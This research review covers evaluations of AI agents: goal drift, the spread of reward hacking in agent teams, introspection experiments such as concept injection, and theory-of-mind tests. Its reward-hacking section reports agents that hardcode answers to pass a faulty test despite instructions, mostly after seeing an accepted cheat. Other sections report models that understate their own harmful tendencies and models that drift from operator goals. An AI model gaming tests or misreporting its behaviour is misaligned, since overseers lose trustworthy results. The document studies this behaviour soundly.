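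Newer models mostly pass the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer ones drifted under pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted during the previous 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

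Some of the others seemed to know the goal but still missed it. In one version, several models put each quarter's new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited, although their instructions required it. They had recovered fully in other settings, so they were capable of it, and their new purchases suggest they had not forgotten the goal. A single drift score can't distinguish such a model from one that has partly adopted the opposite goal.

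Menon and colleagues also tested obedience to the system prompt separately. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profits, and a user message immediately after it told the agent to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted easily in the other tests. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they resisted drift better than Qwen did. There are too few models to estimate a correlation precisely, but these results give little support to the idea that holding a goal is just obeying the system prompt.

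In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through to give the agent the opposite goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. These two models had scored almost perfectly under ordinary pressure. Arike and colleagues had already noted that an agent can resist pressure simply by repeating what it did at the start. That habit could explain both the high scores and the failure to switch, so the scores may not show that the models were following their goal.

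### A cheat in the shared record

The competing pressure in these experiments came from messages and an earlier agent's record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see their teammates' work. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. An agent here is one session of a model, counted again in each round, and about 80 per cent of the sessions used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The sample is large enough to measure how each condition affects that model, but six models are few for drawing conclusions about models in general.

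Every agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong. For example, if the program must count the letter "a" in a word, the faulty test might expect 4 for "banana". A correct program returns 3 and fails the test, but an agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 4 whenever the word is "banana". Agents had instructions not to do this, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

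Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the file contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated. Once it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated.

Agents did not need a team to start cheating. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents with no teammates' work to read, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents whose file was empty cheated when Vaid removed the sentence from their instructions. "Alone" and "in a group" therefore describe the two conditions only roughly, because groups tend to come with information about what gets accepted.

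A later experiment varied how many accepted cheats were in the file. Each figure is the share of 78 agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Based on the first column, someone choosing between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra would pick GPT-4.1. The gap there could be chance, but GPT-4.1 is clearly worse when one accepted cheat is visible. An evaluation without teammates' work would miss this. It would have been accurate for Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may depend on the setting, though, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

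### Permission or method

An accepted cheat suggests to an agent that cheating is allowed, which may make the agent more willing to cheat. It also contains working code, which makes cheating easier. An agent that looked honest only because it couldn't think of a way to cheat may then start cheating.

Vaid has evidence for both. Showing single agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. But the sentence about acceptance had a larger effect, though it contained no code. When a line added to an identical cheat stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The code was the same in both conditions, so the drop must come from how the agents treated the rule. Most still cheated, so permission can't be the whole explanation either. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats,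 and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

Teammates could also help an agent keep to the rule. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat was labelled as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, against 32 per cent of the others. The effect weakened beyond the original conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

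Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so 94 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in practice. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less controlled case, in which a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, including fraudulent ones that agents found while looking for good technique. Such cases are poor evidence of how strongly agents influence one another. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents in one incident probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling which agents saw a cheat.

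### Whose goal the agent is holding

Bandura described people as judging their actions against their own standards. An AI agent's standards may come from its developer's training, the operator who wrote the system prompt, the user, or what its teammates have done without being penalised. Most tests treat one of these as the goal and the rest as pressure, and that choice determines which behaviour counts as good self-regulation.

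Equating self-regulation with holding to a goal is uncomfortable in Menon and colleagues' second simulation. The agent had to order the queue in an emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths put it under pressure, and critical patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. Putting an uninsured patient with a heart attack ahead of an insured one with a sprained ankle counted as drift. Most of the newer models largely followed the instructions and so scored well. Few people would praise a nurse's self-control for doing the same, although the nurse would be very obedient.

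Reversing the instructions would help to show whether the agent was holding to the operator's standard or to one from its training. If an agent abandons "insured first" when the messages plead for the sickest, but keeps to "sickest first" when they plead for the insured, its training is a more likely source of its steadiness than the operator's instructions. Arike and colleagues tested both directions in the trading simulation. The models drifted more from the profit goal than from the emissions goal, but the two sets of messages were worded differently, so it isn't clear whether the models preferred low emissions or the emails arguing for them were more persuasive.

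### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers could use the trading simulation to separate the possible causes of a low score by changing one feature at a time. Some of these changes adapt the work of Arike, Menon and Vaid.

| Possible cause | Change only | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor memory | Repeat the goal before each decision | Drift falls |
| Lack of ability | Call the shares "type A" and "type B" in place of profitable and low-emission | The agent still buys the wrong ones |
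| Unwillingness | Mark a colleague's forbidden purchase as accepted or rejected | Drift is higher after "accepted" |
| Obedience to someone else | Have the operator or the user give the competing instruction | The agent follows one and not the other |

The first change does not fully isolate the effect of memory, because repeating a goal also emphasises it. A control group could get an equally frequent reminder about something else, such as the firm's name. Researchers can also check an agent's memory directly by copying the conversation, asking the agent in one copy what its goal is and letting the other copy continue without the question. This is impossible with people, because asking a person to state the goal reminds them of it.

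The label in the third row has a similar weakness, since an agent might take "accepted" to mean that the rule has changed. Adding a line that says the rule still applies would make this misreading less likely, though an agent might reasonably believe the record instead.

Researchers would have to run seven versions of the simulation: the original, the first two variations, two versions of the third with different labels, and two of the fourth with different instruction-givers. Five of these can run both with and without teammates' work in view. The two label versions can run only in the team setting, because the label has to be attached to a teammate's purchase. That makes twelve conditions, or 1,008 runs for each model at the 84 agents per condition that Vaid usually used.

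## Self-awareness: whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

A language model can name its developer, list its weaknesses and explain its answers. An outsider who had read its documentation and watched it work could often do the same, as human readers did with GPT-4's intentions in InterIntent. Since 2024, several experiments have tested whether models know anything about themselves that such an outsider would miss. They have found signs that models have such knowledge of their internal states at a given moment, but much less evidence that they have it about their general tendencies.

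### What the mirror test can show

The chimpanzees in Gallup's 1970 experiment used a mirror to find the dye on their faces. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* points out that this is hard to explain by simple learning, because animals that pass the mirror test touch the mark without training or trial and error. Passing is therefore good evidence that an animal connects the image with its own body.

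Failing the mark test is harder to interpret. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in which only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed or even paid attention to the mark. The other 80 surely had a sense of self, but they may have had little experience of mirrors or seen no reason to touch a mark. Carrion crows also fail, although, according to *Through the looking glass*, they show the same behavioural and electrical signs of conscious perception as people.

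Researchers also disagree about which animals have passed the mirror test. They have made claims for elephants, dolphins, horses and magpies, and *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* adds cleaner fish. But that paper acknowledges that only the evidence for chimpanzees, and to a lesser degree orangutans, is generally accepted.

Even a clear pass on the mirror test doesn't show that a chimpanzee knows itself better than an observer does. The dye is on its body, where everyone in the room can see it before the chimpanzee does.

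### When people explain themselves as onlookers would

People may not know their own motives as well as they think. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, described in *Stranger than Fiction*, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right, but didn't mention its position when asked for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their behaviour with everyday theories of cause and effect. Someone who believes that shoppers choose stockings for their quality will cite quality, and so would an onlooker. Some philosophers go further and regard self-knowledge in general as mind-reading applied to oneself.

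Nisbett and Wilson also took the similarity between people's explanations and observers' guesses as evidence that people lack inside knowledge. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes the good objection that this confounds the test. If Maria says she left a party because of a headache and her friends guess the same, she may still have felt the headache while they inferred it.

People can report what drove some of their choices more accurately than the stockings study suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants reported how much weight they had given to each feature of the options. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study. But people also see their own choices, so someone who keeps picking the cheapest flat can work out that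 price matters to them, as can anyone watching. According to *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a claim of introspective access has to rule out this kind of self-observation and inference.

A fair test therefore compares the subject with an observer who has the same outward evidence. If the subject is still more accurate about itself, it has privileged access to its own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without watching what they do. No observer has seen everything that a human subject has, so the comparison is always imperfect with people. It is much easier with language models because researchers can give a second model exactly the same text.

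Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can do this by reading what it has just written, since wild text suggests a high temperature. But another model can read the same text, and models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. Song, Lederman and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

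### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with pairs of models. The researchers ask a model what the second character of its response to a prompt would be. If the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also ask whether it would give an even number or choose the option that makes more money. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

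Without training, models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on sets of prompts that neither had seen in training.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
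|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being better at the task. A lack of training examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to change its behaviour, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

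Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer ("Fuji") and then reads off the second letter. Another model can't rely on this method, because it might think of a different mountain. This is a modest kind of privileged access, similar to finding out whether a joke would make you laugh by thinking of the joke.

It also works only for short answers. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting, for example, the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own response correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. This failure matters more for self-awareness than successes such as predicting the second letter of "Fuji", because giving way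 under pressure is a disposition. The training didn't consistently improve scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset either.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama may predict each other badly just because they are very different models. A fairer test would compare models that are nearly identical. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

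The researchers measured which of two nearly identical sentences a model found more probable, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Then they asked the model which sentence was better. If models had privileged access, their answers should have followed their own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. Even within a single model, the correlation between the answers and the probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when the task was to predict the next word.

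Comparing a model with its twin is a very demanding test, because inside knowledge helps only where the two models differ. But a model with good access to its own probabilities should have reached far more than 0.25, regardless of its twin's result. The study is limited mainly by its range, since Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train the models in self-report, and they accept that larger commercial models might do better.

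### Describing habits learned in training

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in a particular way, but not to describe themselves, and then asked them about that behavior. Song, Mahowald and Hu report that one model, trained on examples of insecure computer code, could then produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure." *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model's parameters was enough to produce this effect.

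A useful control is to reverse the trained behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful, then on data that undid this. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first training than before it or after the second. The conversation contained no examples of their own behaviour from which they could have inferred this.

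These experiments show that a model can describe its own habits, but they don't compare its descriptions with an observer's. Anyone who had read the training examples could also report that the code was insecure. Binder and colleagues don't count such cases as introspection, because the fact follows from the training data. Song, Mahowald and Hu add that a model may have learned from ordinary text that unsafe code goes with descriptions of dangerous code. A model trained to be nasty might also rate itself worse only because it says worse things about everyone. Asking it to rate other AI systems too would help check this.

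An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues avoids part of the problem. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Plunkett's team trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The models couldn't have learned these random weights from text about what people usually prefer. But they may have stored the weights as knowledge about themselves during training and reported that knowledge, instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

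### Noticing an injected concept

To test whether a model can observe itself at the time, researchers can change its internal activity and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, in work that the company first published in 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) when it reads "Tell me about bread."
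2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a pattern for "bread".
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials.
4. Add the pattern at one layer of the network, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

A trial counts as a success if the model coherently reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models raised a false alarm. Variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests sometimes raised many false alarms.

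An injection might have made the model say yes to anything. To check, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say yes any more often. The model might also have claimed an injection only because doing so let it talk about bread. When Lindsey told it that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. Random patterns worked less well than real concepts, and the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a greater strength.

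In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected "bread" into its activations for the text before the word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which an observer with only the transcript could not have seen. Accepting the word was still a mistake, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the intention behind it.

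### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment in two large open models with 821 concepts. These are the results at the layer that worked best for each measure, counting only coherent replies:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
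| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Zero false alarms in 30 trials does not show that Qwen's true rate is close to zero. If the rate were nearly 10 per cent, Qwen would still produce none about one time in twenty.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses also tended to come earlier in the reply than right ones. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the reply, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it, and that they name the right concept only because the injection pushes them towards talking about it. If Claude works the same way, Lindsey's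 20 per cent combines a real ability to detect a change with a side effect of the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may sense that something has happened and then make up an explanation. Their controls also show how fragile the result is. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time. It detected real injections more often than that at the same setting, so some of the effect remains.

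Singh and colleagues questioned whether models detect the injection at all. They added trials that left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these as injections too. When "manipulated by text" was one of the possible answers, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

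This is a serious objection to the claim that models can tell when someone has altered their activations, but a weaker one to the claim that they notice a change in themselves, because a strange prompt also changes a model's internal state. Similarly, a person whose drink has been spiked may know that they feel odd without knowing whether the cause is the drink or the flu. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models, because outsiders have no access to their activations.

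They argue that even perfect detection would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own state *as* its state, not just react to it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passed a threshold. Its report would be accurate, and no outsider without the number could match it, but the program would not be examining itself. Lindsey also lists such a representation as a condition of introspective awareness, and accepts that the experiments give only indirect evidence of it.

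Behaviour alone can't settle this, so researchers have begun to study the mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that detection depends on computation spread across several internal directions, which is more complicated than a single threshold. The ability appeared only after post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. But results vary widely with the instructions. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection cut its accuracy on a related injection test from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while the same kind of document helped a Qwen model.

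### Knowing one's own tendencies

Injection experiments are about a model's state at one moment, but developers usually care more about how a model tends to behave. The best evidence on self-knowledge of this kind is negative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine current and older models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behaviour. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of many school and university subjects. They then asked the model to predict those rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

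| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's past behaviour | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (a separate model given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

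More information helped, but asking the model about itself never did better than the alternatives. When a model was shown the exact questions, its answers matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The models seem to apply a theory of how AI assistants behave to themselves, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

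On some of the tests, nearly all the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model, so there was something distinctive for it to know about itself. But those tests involved long tasks and the model saw only the starting point, so its poor predictions may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction. The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, didn't clearly describe themselves better than the small ones did.

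This can be reconciled with Binder and colleagues' results. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's next answer exists inside it while it processes the prompt, so training can teach the model to access it, but a rate across hundreds of situations doesn't exist at any one moment. People have the same difficulty. They can't tell how often they interrupt others by looking inward, so they have to remember, count or ask a friend. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions could be out of date.

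*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that, without special training, leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond. But that ability did not carry over easily between tasks or models. In October, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still treated privileged access in language models as a matter of debate, and its own results didn't settle it. The evidence for privileged access is fairly good for simple facts about a model's current state or next answer, but weak for its dispositions. Privileged access to motives is even harder to assess, because researchers rarely have an independent record of them.

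### True statements, false statements and feelings

A model can describe itself correctly without introspection. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its training text described it that way. If the text had named a different design, the model would probably have repeated that instead. The better experiments therefore change something in the model and check whether its description of itself changes too.

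A false statement is even harder to interpret. If a model predicts that it will never give in to pushback and then does, the prediction may have been an honest mistake or an attempt to look good. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On one set of tests, the models denied all harmful behaviour when the question named a particular model, but gave more varied and informative answers about AI agents in general. So they had relevant knowledge that they did not use when talking about themselves.

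That still doesn't prove deception, which requires an intention to mislead. Training that discourages a model from describing itself as harmful could produce the same denials. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in injection trials where the model answered "no". In its middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes". Macar and colleagues improved detection by about 50 per cent by removing the internal directions involved in refusing requests. Some wrong answers therefore come from how models have learned to talk about themselves rather than from missing information.

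None of these results settles whether a model feels anything. Li and colleagues define awareness by what a system can do and treat consciousness as a separate question, and Lindsey's experiments do not address subjective experience. A system can describe its state correctly without feeling anything, as the program with the threshold presumably does, and a newborn baby presumably feels pain that it can't describe. Introspection would matter more to this question if the higher-order thought theory of consciousness were true, because on that theory a state is conscious when one has a suitable thought about it. Lederman and Mahowald mention this theory but take no position on whether noticing an injection is the right kind of thought.

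## Theory of mind: false-belief tests and what they measure

InterIntent had models guess another player's intentions, but most theory-of-mind tests are about beliefs. Many derive from a marble puzzle that psychologists devised for young children in the 1980s. Language models now solve the original puzzle almost without error. They do worse on longer stories, and recent experiments suggest this is largely because they lose track of what happened and who saw it.

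### The Sally-Anne test

In one false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the Sally and Anne version in 1985. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), children begin to understand other people's beliefs in this way between the ages of four and six.

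The test needs a false belief because a true one wouldn't separate mind-reading from knowledge of the facts. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child who understood Sally's beliefs would say "the basket", but so would a child who just said where the marble was. Once Anne has moved it, the first child still says "the basket", while the second says "the box". The first child also has to hold back the obvious answer, the box, which is one reason scores on these tests correlate with self-control.

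However, someone who had learned always to name the first hiding place would pass the false-belief story without thinking about Sally at all. Researchers can catch this with a second story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box.

Another version of the test uses a misleading label. Someone finds a closed bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. In second-order tests, the test-taker has to say what one person believes about another person's belief.

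### How well the tests agree in people

People who do well on one test of theory of mind don't reliably do well on others. In 2019, Katherine Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay compared various tests in children and adults and found very little agreement among the scores. The tests therefore have poor convergent validity, whether or not theory of mind is distinct from self-awareness and self-regulation. Theory of mind may be several abilities, or some of the tests may measure something else.

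François Quesque and Yves Rossetti argued in 2020 that some of the tests don't require mind-reading, and they proposed two conditions for a valid test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) summarises them. The mental state in question must differ from the test-taker's own, and it must not be possible to get the answer right through a simpler process. Choosing the word "angry" for a photograph of a scowling face may fail the second condition, because knowing about faces could be enough. Premack and Woodruff's experiment with the chimpanzee Sarah fails the first, because she might have chosen what she would have done herself.

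The Sally-Anne test meets the first condition by design, but whether it meets the second depends on the test taker. A four-year-old has probably never heard the story, while a language model has probably read it many times.

### Kosinski, Ullman and Strachan

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent GPT models did very well on false-belief tests, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories for the tests, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised ones. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of the tests as six-year-old children do.

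Tomer Ullman replied the same year with slightly altered tests in which the person no longer has a false belief. In one, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn regardless of the label. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often failed the altered versions. Ullman concluded that the models were probably not using theory of mind. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of test questions, compares the suspected shortcut to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

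The transparent bag also tests whether a model can infer that a person can see through it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many of the errors on Ullman's alterations came from steps like this one, and that many of the errors disappeared when the transparency's implications were spelled out. A model that fails for this reason may still understand beliefs.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared people and models on a wider range of established tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than people on irony and other non-literal language. However, many of the tests had already been published, so they may have been in the model's training data. On the newly written questions in *ToMBench*, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

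Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* that Strachan's team also found that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the tests. This weakens Ullman's argument somewhat, because a model's failure on an altered test is good evidence that it lacks a human ability only if people pass the same test.

### Whether newer models withstand the alterations

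De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because models could by then have memorised the originals. They used seven alterations with two questions each, for a maximum of 14 points. They tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude scored 10, GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini both scored 9. With its reasoning switched off, Claude scored 7.

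Nearly all the models got perfect scores on the standard Sally-Anne tests, including the second-order ones, so reasoning seems to help mainly when a story departs from the familiar pattern. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new ability. The models tested are now well behind the best, so current ones may do better.

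Almost all the models failed two alterations. One again uses transparent containers. In the other, the object is on top of things rather than inside them. Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view when Adu returns, but Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. No model got any credit for this second alteration.

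De Haan and colleagues suggest that one has to picture the scene to see what has changed. Claude may also have recognised a famous puzzle and given its well-known answer. But the official answer is open to question, because someone who left a flower on a chest might well glance there first. De Haan and colleagues report no human scores on these questions, so it isn't clear how many people would agree with the official answers.

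A different problem appears in results reprinted from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues. The questions come from reworded Sally-Anne stories, and in some of these stories the character's belief is true.

| Model | Belief is false | Belief is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview scored nearly the same on average, but o1-preview got every false-belief question right and almost two-thirds of the others wrong. A model that usually named the first hiding place would produce this pattern. If the test had included only false-belief questions, o1-preview would have appeared to understand beliefs perfectly.

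*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly and found no consistent advantage for reasoning across three sets of questions. On stories with up to four levels of beliefs about beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 55 per cent, while its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 scored 69 per cent. Errors were most common in long responses, and the paper concludes that too much reasoning hurts performance.

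A simpler explanation may be that some responses were cut off. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit would fall. A model cut off before it reaches an answer would be marked wrong however well it was reasoning. When the researchers stopped a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 48 to 71 per cent. That could mean that shorter reasoning is better, or that the model now gave answers where it had previously been cut off.

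### CogToM and OmniToM

False-belief tests cover only a small part of theory of mind. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much wider battery of 46 tasks, with about 8,500 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models on it. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 per cent overall. Most scores on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80 and 95 per cent.

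Questions about what other people perceive were far harder, with a median score of about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The models must have favoured particular wrong answers, although the human annotators agreed completely on the right ones. The models had to reply with only a letter, so they could not work through the scene in writing. One spatial task also consists of only five templates with the nouns changed, so a few confusing templates could have a large effect.

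Even the best models had uneven scores. GPT-5.1 got 96 per cent on questions about hidden emotions but only 62 per cent on the see-know task, which tests whether someone understands that people know about what they have seen. Children master the see-know task before they understand hidden emotions. GPT-5.1's low score is even more surprising because it should have had an advantage, having generated most of the questions, and the team revised or dropped questions when its answers differed from the annotators'. Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn about minds from patterns in text and lack children's experience of perceiving things. Novels and advice columns discuss hidden feelings at length but rarely explain that someone outside a room can't see into it.

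*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models read 895 short stories and list the facts of each story and what every character believed. The researchers scored these lists against reference lists using F1, the same measure as InterIntent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 61.6 out of 100. Models were better at recovering the facts of a story than at working out which characters believed them.

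In a second stage, the models received the reference beliefs and classified them. One of the hardest parts was classifying information as private, shared or public, with accuracy ranging from 56 to 75 per cent.

Bawatneh and colleagues also compared the lists with the same models' answers to ordinary questions about the stories. Gemma 3 27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering questions. Other models sometimes answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about something that happened while that character was away. A correct answer to "Where will Sally look?" is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood who knows what.

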